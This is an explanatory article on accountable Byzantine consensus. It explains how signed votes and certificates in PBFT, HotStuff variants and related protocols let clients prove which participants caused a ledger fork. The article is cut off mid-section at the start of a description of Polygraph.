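# Accountable Byzantine consensus: proving who broke an agreement, and what punishment can achieve

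## What agreement protocols promise and what fails above the fault threshold

An agreement protocol, or consensus protocol, is a set of rules by which computers that exchange messages settle on one common result. A standard use is a shared ledger in which several firms record payments to one another. Each firm keeps its own full copy, and none will let another hold the master copy. For every new payment, the firms' computers must agree whether it is valid and where it comes in the sequence. If the copies diverge, a customer can spend the same money twice, once with firms that hold one version and once with firms that hold the other. Accountable Byzantine consensus is the study of protocols that leave evidence when this happens, so that the members can prove which of them broke the rules.

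### Safety, liveness and Byzantine faults

A participant is a computer that runs the protocol, and an honest participant is one that follows it. Safety guarantees that no two honest participants ever accept conflicting results as final. For a ledger, *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) requires that, of any two finalised sequences of transactions, one must be the beginning of the other, so a slow participant may lag behind the rest but may not contradict them. Liveness guarantees that the group eventually decides every valid request.

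Safety and liveness are each easy to achieve alone. A ledger that never records anything is safe, and one in which each firm records whatever arrives first is live. Xu (2026), in *Distributed Security*, traces the distinction to Leslie Lamport's work in 1977 and notes that a safety violation happens within finite time, whereas only an infinite wait can violate liveness. This difference matters for evidence because a safety violation leaves two conflicting records that can be compared, while a payment that has not yet gone through might still do so.

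The name "Byzantine" comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger and must adopt the same plan, but some of them may be traitors. A traitorous commander can order one lieutenant to attack and another to retreat. When the lieutenants compare orders, the one told to attack hears that the commander "said 'retreat'" and cannot tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol, including coordinated deception. It need not be malicious, and *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) cites both attacks and software errors as reasons to defend against such faults.

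Digital signatures let the lieutenants identify a traitorous commander. A sender computes a signature from a message and a secret key, and anyone can check it against the sender's public key. Lamport and colleagues assumed that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed, and that anyone can verify a general's signature. The lieutenants now forward the signed orders to each other, and both see the commander's signature on "attack" and on "retreat". Signing conflicting messages where the protocol allows only one is called equivocation. The two signed orders prove that the commander is the traitor, and either lieutenant could show them to someone who was not there.

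### Partial synchrony

With signed messages, the algorithm of Lamport and colleagues works with any number of traitors. But the generals must be able to detect that a message is missing, which requires a known limit on delivery time, and the internet has no such limit. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defined the model that most later protocols use. Messages may take arbitrarily long until some moment that no participant knows, called the global stabilisation time, and from then on they arrive within a known bound. In a second version of the model, a fixed bound holds throughout, but nobody knows its value. The model allows for outages and network attacks but assumes that they eventually end.

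Before the network stabilises, participants can't tell whether a silent participant has crashed, is refusing to answer or has a bad connection. They also can't wait for stabilisation before deciding, because they can't tell when it has happened. Protocols for this setting must therefore guarantee safety however late messages arrive, but they only have to guarantee liveness once the network has stabilised.

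Let n be the number of participants and t the number of faulty ones that the protocol is built to tolerate. Dwork and colleagues compared the smallest n that suffices for a given t under different assumptions:

| Kind of fault | Known delivery bound | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Participants stop and stay silent | any number of faults | 2t+1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number of faults | 3t+1 |
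| Byzantine, without signatures | 3t+1 | 3t+1 |

The right-hand column shows that, under partial synchrony, signatures do not raise the number of Byzantine faults that a group can tolerate. They are useful to an accountable protocol because of what they allow the group to prove once it has failed.

### Why the group needs 3t+1 participants

Castro and Liskov give a short counting argument for this number. Up to t participants may be faulty and never answer, so the protocol must proceed on n − t replies. But the t participants that did not answer may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case t of the replies may come from faulty participants. For honest replies to outnumber faulty ones, n − 2t must exceed t, so n must be at least 3t + 1.

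That argument explains the figure but doesn't quite prove that no cleverer protocol could manage with fewer participants. The proof by Dwork and colleagues does, and its trick is also the basic attack on any agreement protocol. Suppose a protocol could tolerate two faults among six participants. We can divide the six into pairs P, Q and R and consider three situations.

1. P and Q start with the value 0, and R has crashed. The protocol tolerates two faults, so P and Q must decide without R. They must decide 0, since for all they know R is honest, slow and also holding 0.
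2. Q and R start with the value 1, and P has crashed. By the same reasoning Q and R decide 1.
3. P starts with 0, R starts with 1, and Q is faulty. Q behaves towards P exactly as in the first situation and towards R exactly as in the second, while messages between P and R are held up for longer than either pair needs to decide.

In the third situation P has received the same messages as in the first, so it decides 0. R decides 1 for the corresponding reason, and the two honest pairs have finalised different values. Signatures do not prevent this, because Q forges nothing. It signs its own messages and sends different ones to P and R. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), which presents the same proof, points out that the proof needs both Q's conflicting messages and the lack of a known limit on delays between P and R. If Q could only crash, or if messages between P and R had to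 arrive within a known time, a group could survive a larger share of faults.

The threshold t is a design assumption that someone has to make true. Castro and Liskov assume that participants fail independently. They think ensuring this against a deliberate attacker takes some effort, and that each machine should run a different implementation of the software and a different operating system, with its own root password and administrator. Seven machines with one administrator may have a single point of failure.

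### Quorum intersection

Protocols with 3t+1 participants reach decisions by signed votes. A result becomes final when it has votes from 2t+1 participants, a group known as a quorum, and the collected signatures form a quorum certificate that anyone can check. The size is a compromise. If t participants stay silent, the remaining 2t+1 can still form a quorum, so the protocol does not stall. And any two quorums must overlap, because together they contain more votes than there are participants:

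(2t+1) + (2t+1) − (3t+1) = t+1.

Any two quorums thus share at least t+1 members. If at most t participants are faulty, at least one shared member is honest, and honest participants vote only once per round. Two certificates for different results in the same round would require that member to vote twice, so they cannot both exist.

With seven firms and t = 2, a quorum is five firms, so any two quorums share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members. At most two firms are faulty, so at least one of the shared members is non-faulty.

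This argument does not depend on timing. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of the widely deployed agreement protocol Tendermint, that Tendermint's safety proof uses only the limit on faults and the intersection of quorums, so safety holds even before the network stabilises. Voting often takes several rounds, so a protocol also needs a mechanism to preserve safety from one round to the next. In Tendermint, a participant that has cast its final vote for a block "locks" on that block, and may support another only after seeing that a quorum backed that other block in a sufficiently recent round.

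### Three faulty participants out of seven

Now suppose that f, the number of participants that are actually faulty, exceeds t by one. Call the seven firms A to G, and suppose that C, D and E have agreed to cheat. A customer working with them signs two payments that spend the same balance. It is C's turn to propose the next entry, and the connection between A and B on one side and F and G on the other is slow.

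C sends A and B a proposal for the first payment, and sends F and G a proposal for the second. A and B vote for the first payment. C, D and E also sign votes for it and send them only to A and B, which gives A and B five valid signatures and therefore a certificate. C, D and E then sign votes for the second payment and send them to F and G, who also have five signatures once they add their own. All four honest firms have followed the protocol and hold valid certificates, but the two pairs have finalised conflicting ledgers.

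The two quorums still overlap in three members, as the arithmetic requires. This overlap normally protects safety because it includes at least one honest participant, but here its members are C, D and E, the culprits.

Their double signatures also expose them. The two certificates carry ten signatures from seven firms, and C, D and E each appear twice. Once the connection recovers and A sends its certificate to F, either can identify all three. The overlap between two such certificates always has at least t+1 members, and each of them has signed two conflicting votes in one round, which an honest participant never does. So however many participants are faulty, a fork of this kind provides proof against at least t+1 of them.

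The argument is this simple only when both certificates come from the same round. An honest participant may legitimately vote for one result in an early round and another in a later round if it has seen evidence that justifies the change. According to Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, a fork between certificates from different rounds need not involve any equivocation, and much of the difficulty in designing accountable protocols comes from that case.

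A group can prevent some forks by requiring more votes, so that it stops instead of splitting when too many members misbehave. If the seven firms required six signatures, any two quorums would share at least five members, so four cheats could not make up the whole overlap. But two silent firms would then be enough to halt the ledger. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden give the general limit under partial synchrony. If a protocol keeps its records consistent whenever less than a fraction α of participants is faulty, and keeps making progress whenever less than a fraction β is, then α + 2β cannot exceed 1. A group that wants to keep making progress with anything up to a third of its members faulty needs β = 1/3, so α is at most 1/3 and a larger coalition can split it.

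### Preventing, suspecting and proving

An accountable protocol has that same limit but adds a second guarantee for when it is exceeded. *Polygraph*, by Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, defines the two guarantees as follows. While f ≤ t, all honest participants that decide reach the same decision. If two honest participants ever decide differently, every honest participant eventually holds proof of guilt for at least t+1 participants. No protocol can guarantee proof against more than t+1, because that many faulty participants are enough to cause the disagreement and there may be no others. The second guarantee applies only when honest participants decide differently. If three faulty firms out of seven had instead stayed silent, there would have been only four votes, one fewer than necessary. The ledger would have stopped, and the definition would not have guaranteed evidence against anyone.

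*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies a weaker property, forensic support. A protocol has this property if, after a safety violation, someone can collect and combine honest participants' records to obtain proof of guilt, even if the protocol does not automatically give every honest participant that proof.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden define a proof of guilt as a set of messages that the honest participants could not receive in any execution of the protocol where the accused participant behaves correctly. C's two signed votes meet this definition. The test does not rely on other participants' accusations, which matters because above the fault threshold most of the accusers may themselves be cheating. Sheng and colleagues observe that such a proof can convince a party outside the group without any assumption about how many members are honest.

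Ordinary fault tolerance prevents a limited number of failures from affecting a ledger's users. It can "mask a bounded number" of them, as *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006) puts it, so users never notice when a minority misbehaves. Proof of guilt becomes useful when masking has failed, but it does not undo a double payment.

It is different again from suspicion. A participant that does not answer is suspect, but under partial synchrony it could still be innocent, however long it has been silent. Acting on suspicion can be dangerous. Dwork and colleagues warned that a protocol which treats lateness as a fault could soon consider every participant faulty if its time limit is too short. Castro and Liskov described an attack on two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, that relied on timing for safety. An attacker could compromise the service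 by delaying honest machines until the others marked them as faulty and expelled them, which is generally easier than breaking into those machines.

"Guilt" in this technical sense doesn't require intent. The evidence shows only that someone used C's secret key to sign two incompatible votes. That could have been a thief who had stolen the key or an operator who carelessly ran two copies of the same machine. Castro and Liskov settle the case of the thief by definition, since they don't count a participant as non-faulty if an attacker can forge its signature. This definition is reasonable for a proof about protocols, but less obviously reasonable when evidence of guilt costs somebody money.

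### Origins

Researchers built accountable systems for network storage and content distribution in the 2000s, and *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) offered a general method for linking observed faults to the machine responsible. In the 2010s, the designers of proof-of-stake blockchains, public ledgers whose participants lock up a deposit to gain voting weight, added penalties based on such evidence. Tendermint, first proposed in 2014, destroys part of a participant's deposit if the participant signs twice, and the Casper protocol also confiscates deposits when signatures conflict. The motive was partly financial, as *Accountable Liveness* (2025) notes that participants in such systems may deviate for profit and treat a safety violation as collateral damage. Consensus protocols began to include accountability in their formal definition in 2019, when Civit and colleagues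 first presented Polygraph at a workshop.

Groups of AI agents that keep a common record or divide work among themselves also need to agree. Agents that run copies of one model may all fail together, which would violate the assumption that faults are independent. How far signed evidence, exclusion and forfeited deposits can restrain these agents is an open question, particularly if an agent can easily return under a new identity or is not deterred by the penalty.

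## How signed votes identify the culprits in PBFT and HotStuff

When two conflicting certificates come from the same round, the participants who signed both are guilty. When they come from different rounds, the same comparison can implicate an honest participant and miss a guilty one. Sheng and colleagues worked out what evidence identifies the culprits in the second case for several well-known protocols. They found that the evidence depends on small implementation details, such as one field in a vote, that don't affect a protocol's safety or speed. Two versions of a protocol can therefore work equally well until the ledger forks, but only one may leave usable evidence.

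### Measuring forensic support

Sheng and colleagues describe forensic support with three numbers. Suppose more than t but at most m participants are faulty, and two honest participants have accepted conflicting results. A protocol has (m, k, d)-forensic support if a client can then use the message logs of k honest participants to prove at least d participants guilty. A client is anyone who uses the ledger and notices the conflict, and a log contains every message a participant received while running the protocol.

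A designer wants m and d to be large and k to be small. The number d cannot exceed t+1, the smallest number of cheats that can cause a fork. For protocols that decide a single value, the best result is (2t, 1, t+1). For the seven firms A to G, where t = 2, this is (4, 1, 3). With up to four cheats, one honest firm's log is then enough to prove three of them guilty.

The client can request logs from every participant and check the signatures in those it receives, so it does not need to know in advance which participants are honest. Although a faulty participant can withhold evidence, it cannot forge an honest participant's signature.

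### Locks and status certificates in PBFT

PBFT is the protocol that Castro and Liskov published in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, and many later protocols follow its structure. Its rounds are called views, and each view has a number and a single leader. Sheng and colleagues analyse a simplified version that decides one value and in which the leader collects the votes. A view has four steps:

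1. The leader proposes a value.
2. Each participant signs a first vote for the proposal. Once the leader has 2t+1 first votes, it combines them into a prepare certificate and sends this to everyone.
3. A participant that receives the prepare certificate "locks" on the value, records the view number and signs a second vote. The leader combines 2t+1 second votes into a commit certificate.
4. A participant that receives the commit certificate accepts the value as final.

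If a view stalls, the participants move on to the next view and its leader. Somebody may already have accepted a value in the old view without the new leader knowing, so each participant sends the new leader a signed report of its most recent lock. The leader waits for 2t+1 reports and must propose the value with the most recent lock among them. If none of them contains a lock, it may propose any value. The leader attaches these reports, together called the status certificate, to its proposal so that the others can check its choice. An honest participant that has locked on one value votes for another only if a valid status certificate justifies the change.

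This works as long as at most two of the seven firms are faulty. If any firm has accepted payment X, then five firms signed second votes for it, and at least three of those are honest and locked on X. Only four firms are left besides those three, so any set of five reports includes at least one from the three.

### Conflicting results in different views

If C, D and E sign second votes for both X and a conflicting payment Y in one view, their signatures prove that they broke the protocol. The client needs no logs, because each final result comes with its commit certificate. But C, D and E can also split the ledger without voting twice in the same view.

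C leads view 1 and proposes X to A, B, D and E, but not to F or G. C and those four firms lock on X and sign second votes. C sends the resulting commit certificate only to A, which accepts X as final.

F leads view 2. The reports from A and B are slow to arrive. F and G truthfully report that they have no lock, and C, D and E falsely report the same. F now has five reports with no lock among them, so it proposes Y in good faith, and C, D, E, F and G sign first votes for it. When B's connection recovers, B receives the proposal and the prepare certificate for Y and replaces its old lock with the newer one, as the protocol requires. C, D and E withhold their second votes, so the view stalls.

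G leads view 3. B, D, E, F and G report their locks on Y and vote for it, while C stays silent. F receives a commit certificate and accepts Y as final.

| View | Evidence | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commit certificate for X | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | Status certificate with no locks | C, D, E, F, G |
| 2 | Prepare certificate for Y | C, D, E, F, G |
| 3 | Commit certificate for Y | B, D, E, F, G |

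Both commit certificates include votes from B, D and E. If the client treated this overlap as proof of guilt, it would convict B, which is honest, and fail to identify C as a culprit.

A participant may sign a second vote for X only after locking on X. C, D and E signed such votes in view 1, then signed false reports in view 2 that they had no lock. No participant that follows the protocol can sign both statements. The client can therefore identify C, D and E by finding the firms that signed both the commit certificate from view 1 and the status certificate from view 2. Like any two quorums, these two groups of signers share at least t+1 members.

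In general, the client needs the status certificate from the first later view in which a lock on a conflicting value formed, because honest participants may have legitimately changed their locks after that view. To find it, the client asks all participants for the proposals made between the two final results and checks their status certificates. The most recent lock in the certificate, if there is one, must be on a different value from the first result and come from the same view as that result or an earlier one. The status certificate from view 2 passes because it contains no locks. The one from view 3 fails because it contains locks made in view 2, so nobody can use it against B.

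A status certificate may also contain two equally recent locks on different values. In that case, the prepare certificates behind those locks conflict, and at least t+1 participants signed both.

One honest participant's log is enough because a prepare certificate needs 2t+1 votes. If at most 2t participants are faulty, at least one honest participant voted in the crucial view and received the status certificate with the proposal. Signed PBFT therefore has (2t, 1, t+1)-forensic support. Civit and colleagues used a stricter definition, in which the participants that disagree must identify the culprits themselves, and had argued that PBFT could not be made accountable without significant changes.

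### Why the votes need signatures

PBFT also has a faster version in which ordinary votes carry message authentication codes, or MACs, instead of signatures. When PBFT was new, a computer could produce a MAC about a thousand times faster than a signature. A MAC is a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the recipient. The recipient can check the code, but could also have produced it, because it holds the same key. If D sends A a vote for X, A can verify that the vote came from D but cannot prove it to anyone else.

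Sheng and colleagues show that this version has no forensic support, even when only t+1 participants are faulty and the logs of all the honest ones are available. They use a standard proof method, describing two possible worlds that have different culprits but produce the same evidence. Suppose a client treats a payment as final once three of the seven firms report it, since at most two are supposed to be faulty.

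In one world, A, B and C are the cheats. D leads the view and proposes Y. C, D, E, F and G vote for it, and D, E and F accept it. A, B and C then forge logs in which D proposed X and both D and E voted for it. They compute the codes those messages need with the keys they share with D and E, and report X as final.

In the other world, D, E and F are the cheats. D did propose X to A, B and C, and D and E did vote for it, so A, B and C accepted X honestly. D, E and F then delete their votes for X from their logs, forge votes for Y from C, and report Y as final.

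In both worlds, the client hears X from A, B and C and Y from D, E and F, and the logs supporting each claim are the same. Any evidence that convicted A, B or C in the first world would therefore convict an innocent firm in the second. The client cannot convict D, E or F for the same reason. With signatures, the worlds would look different, because A, B and C could not forge a vote for X from D.

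### Why HotStuff has no status certificate

Status certificates require many signatures in large groups. The new leader has to send everyone 2t+1 reports, and each report may need its own certificate of 2t+1 signatures. With 100 participants, this can mean 100 × 67 × 67, or about 450,000 signatures, for one change of leader. Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018) wanted a protocol for groups of hundreds or even thousands, so in *HotStuff* a new leader attaches only the most recent prepare certificate it knows of. If this certificate is a single combined signature, 100 participants receive 100 signatures in total.

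HotStuff needs an extra vote to make this work. After receiving a prepare certificate, participants sign a middle vote to confirm that they have it. They lock on the value and sign the final vote only when 2t+1 participants have confirmed. So if any honest participant is locked, at least t+1 honest participants hold the prepare certificate, and the new leader will hear of it from one of them. A participant locked on X votes for Y only if the proposal for Y comes with a prepare certificate from a later view than the participant's lock.

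The saving removes the evidence used to convict C, D and E in PBFT. In view 2 they still hide from F what they know about X, but F no longer forwards their reports to the others. The client has to rely on the votes of C, D and E instead.

In the same attack on HotStuff, F proposes Y in view 2 with no earlier certificate attached. F and G have no locks, so they may vote for it. C, D and E also vote for it, although their locks on X forbid this, and the five votes form a prepare certificate. In view 3, G proposes Y again and attaches the certificate from view 2. B is locked on X from view 1, but the certificate is newer than its lock, so B may vote for Y.

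C, D and E have now signed both the commit certificate for X in view 1 and the prepare certificate for Y in view 2. This proves they broke the protocol only if the client can show that the proposal in view 2 had no certificate recent enough to release them from their locks.

### One field in the vote

Sheng and colleagues compare three variants of HotStuff that differ only in what a first vote contains besides the view number and the proposed value.

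In HotStuff-view, the vote also contains the view number of the attached certificate. The votes for Y in view 2 contain a zero, since there was no earlier certificate. Together with the commit certificate for X, these votes prove that C, D and E broke the voting rule. B's vote in view 3 contains a 2, which shows that B was allowed to switch its vote. One honest replica's log is enough if it includes the prepare certificate from view 2, and the proof is shorter than in PBFT because the client does not need a full set of lock reports.

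In HotStuff-hash, which corresponds to the basic algorithm that Yin and colleagues published, each vote contains a hash of the attached certificate. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The vote therefore commits the voter to a particular certificate without revealing which view that certificate came from. To identify the view, the client also needs the leader's original proposal, which may be in a different log from the prepare certificate containing the votes. For example, F and G might have only the proposal, while A and B have only the prepare certificate. Two honest logs might then not be enough, but any three will include both pieces of evidence. In general, the client needs t+1 honest logs.

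In HotStuff-null, votes contain no extra field. This variant is as safe as the others when at most t participants are faulty, but a client can no longer tell whether a voter had an excuse. Two worlds again show why. In both, C leads every view, A to E sign a commit certificate for X in view 1, and C to G sign one for Y in view 3.

- In one world, C, D and E are faulty. No certificate for Y forms in view 2, and they vote for Y in view 3 in violation of their locks.
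- In the other, A, B and C are faulty. They break their own locks in view 2 and join F and G in forming a prepare certificate for Y. In view 3, C shows this certificate only to D and E, which are then right to vote for Y. A and B delete all trace of it.

The logs of A, B, F and G are identical in the two worlds. In the first world only these logs are honest, so any proof against D and E must come from them. But the same logs could exist in the second world, where D and E are honest, so they cannot prove that either is faulty. Only C is faulty in both worlds, so the client can convict at most one participant. With one more faulty participant, the protocol cannot guarantee any conviction.

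### The results compared

The results below are for groups with n = 3t+1. For the bottom three protocols, m and k are as favourable to the client as possible, with the fewest faults that can cause a fork and logs from every honest participant.

| Protocol | Most faults (m) | Honest logs (k) | Culprits proved (d) | d for seven firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 2t | 1 | t+1 | 3 |
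| HotStuff-view | 2t | 1 | t+1 | 3 |
| VABA | 2t | 1 | t+1 | 3 |
| HotStuff-hash | 2t | t+1 | t+1 | 3 |
| HotStuff-null | t+1 | 2t | 1 | 1 |
| PBFT with MACs | t+1 | 2t | 0 | 0 |
| Algorand | t+1 | 2t | 0 | 0 |

Apart from HotStuff-null, these protocols allow a client to convict either t+1 participants or nobody.

VABA is a protocol for networks in which messages may always take arbitrarily long. Each participant leads its own copy of a HotStuff-like vote, and the group then draws one leader at random and discards the other copies. The draw produces a proof of which leader won. With a few changes to the original protocol, including the extra view number in the vote, the client can check that proof and then identify the culprits as in HotStuff-view.

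Algorand, a blockchain protocol that assumes a known limit on delivery times, has a different weakness, because faulty participants can break agreement by withholding messages, which leaves no incriminating signature. A small random committee votes at each step, and a participant may change its position if it has not received enough votes for the current one. Suppose the participants form three groups, P, Q and R, where R contains more than a third of all participants and every member of R is faulty. R sends its votes to P but not to Q. P therefore receives enough votes to accept a result, but Q does not and changes its position. R pretends that it missed Q's votes, changes too, and then helps Q to accept the opposite result. Afterwards Q reports that R sent it nothing, and R reports that Q sent it nothing. The client would see the same logs if Q were faulty and R honest, so it cannot tell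 which group is at fault.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues later found a second obstacle in protocols with random committees (*Player-Replaceability and Forensic Support are Two Sides of the Same (Crypto) Coin*). In a large group, hardly anyone serves on two committees, so certificates from different rounds have almost no signers in common. When the researchers gave HotStuff random committees, it lost its forensic support. They then designed a new protocol in which a participant must collect messages from two thirds of a round's committee before entering the next round. This collection, a "transition certificate", shows that the participant was up to date, so a faulty committee member can no longer blame a wrong vote on delays in earlier messages. As long as somewhat less than two thirds of all participants are faulty, a fork provides proof against a number of participants equal to at least a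 third of the expected committee size.

### When too many participants are faulty

The limit in the table is 2t because 2t+1 faulty participants can form certificates by themselves. Suppose that C, D, E, F and G are all faulty. A accepts X in view 1 with a certificate from A, B, C, D and E, and B accepts Y in view 3 with a certificate from C, D, E, F and G. No honest firm has received anything from view 2. C, D and E signed both certificates, but the same two certificates could have arisen if D and E were honest and A, B, C, F and G were faulty. In that case, the faulty firms could have formed a certificate in view 2 that gave D and E a valid reason to change their votes, and then hidden it. The two certificates therefore cannot prove that D and E are guilty.

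This limit does not apply to every protocol. LibraBFT, a version of HotStuff built for the Facebook-backed cryptocurrency Diem, decides a growing chain of blocks instead of a single value. Each block contains the certificate for an earlier block, and a participant must receive the chain leading to a block before accepting it. An honest participant that has accepted a result therefore holds all the certificates behind it. Sheng and colleagues prove that LibraBFT has (n−2, 1, t+1)-forensic support, which covers any case where two honest participants are left to disagree. *Accountable Liveness* cites several other designs that remain accountable when all but two participants are faulty.

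Protocols that tolerate a larger share of faults face a more fundamental limit. If messages arrive within a known time, a group of 2t+1 can tolerate t faults, so seven firms can tolerate three faulty members instead of two. But Sheng and colleagues prove that after a fork in such a group, nobody can guarantee proof against more than one participant.

The seven firms must be able to carry on when any three of them are silent. A, B, C and D must therefore be able to accept X without hearing from E, F and G, and D, E, F and G must be able to accept Y without hearing from A, B and C. Suppose D takes part in both decisions. A, B and C say that E, F and G sent them nothing, and E, F and G say the same about A, B and C. Only D has signed messages on both sides. One of the two groups is lying and working with D, but the evidence would be the same whichever group it was, even if the client could read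 the records of every participant, including the faulty ones.

The general limit in this argument is n − 2t culprits, which is one when n = 2t+1 and t+1 when n = 3t+1. Seven firms built to survive three faults can convict one culprit when they fail, while seven built to survive two can convict three. For a given number of firms, raising the fault threshold therefore reduces the number of culprits that can be convicted.

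### Signatures that name their signers

All these procedures compare lists of signers, so a certificate must show who signed it. But HotStuff as first published uses threshold signatures, in which any 2t+1 participants can combine their partial signatures into one short signature that anyone can check against a single public key. The combined signature proves that enough participants voted, but it need not reveal which ones.

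In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), Boneh and Komlo distinguish two existing kinds of threshold signature. A private one reveals nothing about the signers, while an accountable one identifies all of them and makes it infeasible for one quorum to frame another. They also propose a hybrid that hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a secret tracing key identify them. A ledger that used the hybrid could keep its members' votes confidential, but its clients would need the key holder's help to investigate a fork.

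Sheng and colleagues replace HotStuff's threshold signatures with multisignatures. A multisignature also combines many signatures into one, but it comes with a list of bits, one per participant, showing who signed. For the seven firms in alphabetical order, a certificate signed by A to E has the list 1111100, and one signed by C to G has 0011111. Both lists have a 1 in the third, fourth and fifth positions, so C, D and E signed both certificates. The list adds one bit per participant to every certificate. This is negligible for seven firms, but certificates now grow with the group instead of having a fixed size.

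### An honest vote that looks guilty

A forensic procedure also has to allow for everything an honest participant might do. Sheng and colleagues found that HotStuff-view could incriminate an innocent participant under the original voting rule, which lets a participant vote for the value it is locked on, however old the attached certificate is.

Suppose B locks on X in view 4 and signs a final vote for it. In view 5, it receives a valid certificate for Y and changes its lock. In view 6, the leader proposes Y again but attaches an old certificate from view 3. B is locked on Y, so the original rule allows it to vote, and its vote contains the number 3. A client who compares this vote with B's earlier vote for X will conclude that B abandoned a lock from view 4 because of a certificate from view 3. B's signed votes therefore match the definition of guilt even though B followed the protocol.

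The solution is to tighten the voting rule so that when a proposal repeats the value a participant is locked on, the attached certificate must come from the same view as the lock. B would then refuse to vote in view 6. According to Sheng and colleagues, the extra check does not affect safety or liveness. Tests of whether the protocol reaches agreement would therefore have missed the flaw, which would have shown up only in an investigation after a fork.

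### From Diem to XDC

Sheng and colleagues built a forensic module for Diem. One component stored the certificates that each validator received, and a second, run by clients, regularly collected them and looked for conflicts. A dashboard displayed the conflicting blocks and the culprits' public keys. To test the module, they ran two copies of a validator with the same identity, a technique called Twins. In a group of four, for example, two validators each had a twin. One honest validator could communicate only with the originals and the other only with the twins, so the two honest validators finalised different blocks. This setup produced only conflicts within one view, so they added a way to drop selected types of message to create the harder conflicts between views.

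In 2021 the module was being considered for Diem. That August, Diem (2021) revised its protocol to commit blocks in two steps instead of three, which made changing leaders less efficient. The proof for LibraBFT covered the three-step version, so the revised protocol would have needed a new analysis. The Diem project closed in early 2022 without launching its currency.

The idea remained in use in the XDC blockchain, which also runs a version of HotStuff. *Accountability and Forensics in Blockchains* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) made forensics a central part of XDC's new design, and the paper's first author had also worked on the Diem module. XDC Network's code, in a version dated 2024, follows the same order as the procedures above. When a new certificate does not belong to the chain that a participant has already accepted, the software first looks for two conflicting certificates from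 the same round. If it finds none, it searches earlier rounds for the relevant pair. It then sends a report listing the signers of both certificates to a monitoring server.

Sheng and colleagues guarantee proof against t+1 participants, which is 36 in a committee of 108 validators. XinFin's marketing piece *Welcome to XDPoS 2.0* describes a committee of that size and promises more than the theory supports when it states that after a breach "every malicious actor is identified with cryptographic integrity". If 50 validators had conspired, 14 of them might have left no evidence.

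## Protocols that deliver proof of guilt to every honest participant

Forensic support leaves the evidence scattered among the honest participants. In the attack on PBFT, A holds the commit certificate for X, while F, which led view 2, holds the lock reports that incriminate C, D and E. Neither record proves anything alone, and PBFT has no step in which A and F exchange them. Accountability requires the protocol itself to deliver the proof to every honest participant. This takes extra communication, which later designs have tried to reduce.

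### Whether PBFT is accountable

In 2021, Civit and colleagues proved that PBFT, HotStuff and Tendermint are not accountable. That year, Sheng and colleagues proved that a client can convict t+1 participants after a fork in signed PBFT. Both results are correct, but they use different definitions.

Civit and colleagues describe a checking procedure that receives only one honest participant's records. If two honest participants have disagreed, the procedure must eventually name at least t+1 culprits, whichever honest participant's records it receives and however many participants are faulty. Sheng and colleagues instead let a client question the whole group, and their guarantee for PBFT holds only up to 2t faults.

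The negative proof relies on several faulty leaders in a row. As in the earlier attack, at least t+1 participants that helped to finalise X later hide this from a new leader. This time, the new leader and the next few are also faulty. These leaders withhold the false lock reports and pass on only the new value Y, until an honest participant that never saw the reports accepts it. When that participant and an honest one that finalised X discover their disagreement, neither can tell who lied.

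Civit and colleagues showed that the problem remains even if each message carries the earlier signed messages that justify it, going back t − 1 views. A longer history might work, but by their estimate it would require sending Ω(κ²n⁵) bits, where n is the number of participants and κ is the security parameter, which determines the length of a signature. The symbol Ω means that the number of bits grows at least as fast as κ²n⁵. Doubling the number of participants multiplies n⁵ by 32.

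A client that can question everyone will still find the reports if at most 2t participants are faulty, and Civit and colleagues do not dispute this. They had observed that separate clients cannot hold a group to account once two thirds of it is faulty, and they cite Sheng and colleagues as confirmation.

Researchers took longer to agree on terminology. *As easy as ABC* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) listed Sheng and colleagues' versions of PBFT and HotStuff as accountable for up to 2n/3 faults. *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) classifies the same work as providing forensic support but not accountability.

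### PeerReview and the silent suspect

In PeerReview, each machine keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives and of its software's inputs and outputs. Any other machine can request this log and replay it through a reference copy of the software. If the replay produces messages that differ from those in the log, the logged machine has broken the protocol. Nobody has to write a formal description of correct behaviour, but the software must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs.

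Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this with a server that has ten units of storage to lend. It lends five to C and then, while C is still using them, promises eight to A. Each reply looks correct to the client that receives it. Replaying the server's log shows that it had only five units left when it promised eight.

The audit needs the suspect's cooperation, and silence is not proof of guilt, so PeerReview has two verdicts. A machine is "exposed" if another machine holds proof against it, and "suspected" if it has failed to acknowledge a message. Suspicion ends when the machine responds. Until then, the other machines can refuse to deal with it, but a culprit that stays silent may remain a suspect forever.

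Civit and colleagues designed Polygraph to avoid this weakness. The 2026 paper goes too far in describing PeerReview as producing only permanent suspicion, without evidence that outsiders could verify. Haeberlen and colleagues define exposure as having proof against a machine, although a faulty machine may be able to prevent its own exposure.

PeerReview also scales poorly if it must catch every fault, because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. In experiments, this limited it to systems of hundreds of machines. If users accept a high probability of detection instead of certainty, the message overhead grows only logarithmically. Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a multicast system, none of which has to reach consensus.

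### Polygraph

Polygraph requires participants to justify their messages when they send them, so no one has to request a log afterwards. It builds on DBFT, a consensus protocol that does not depend on a single leader's proposal. In its basic form, the group chooses between 0 and 1. Each participant starts with an estimate, and every round has three steps:

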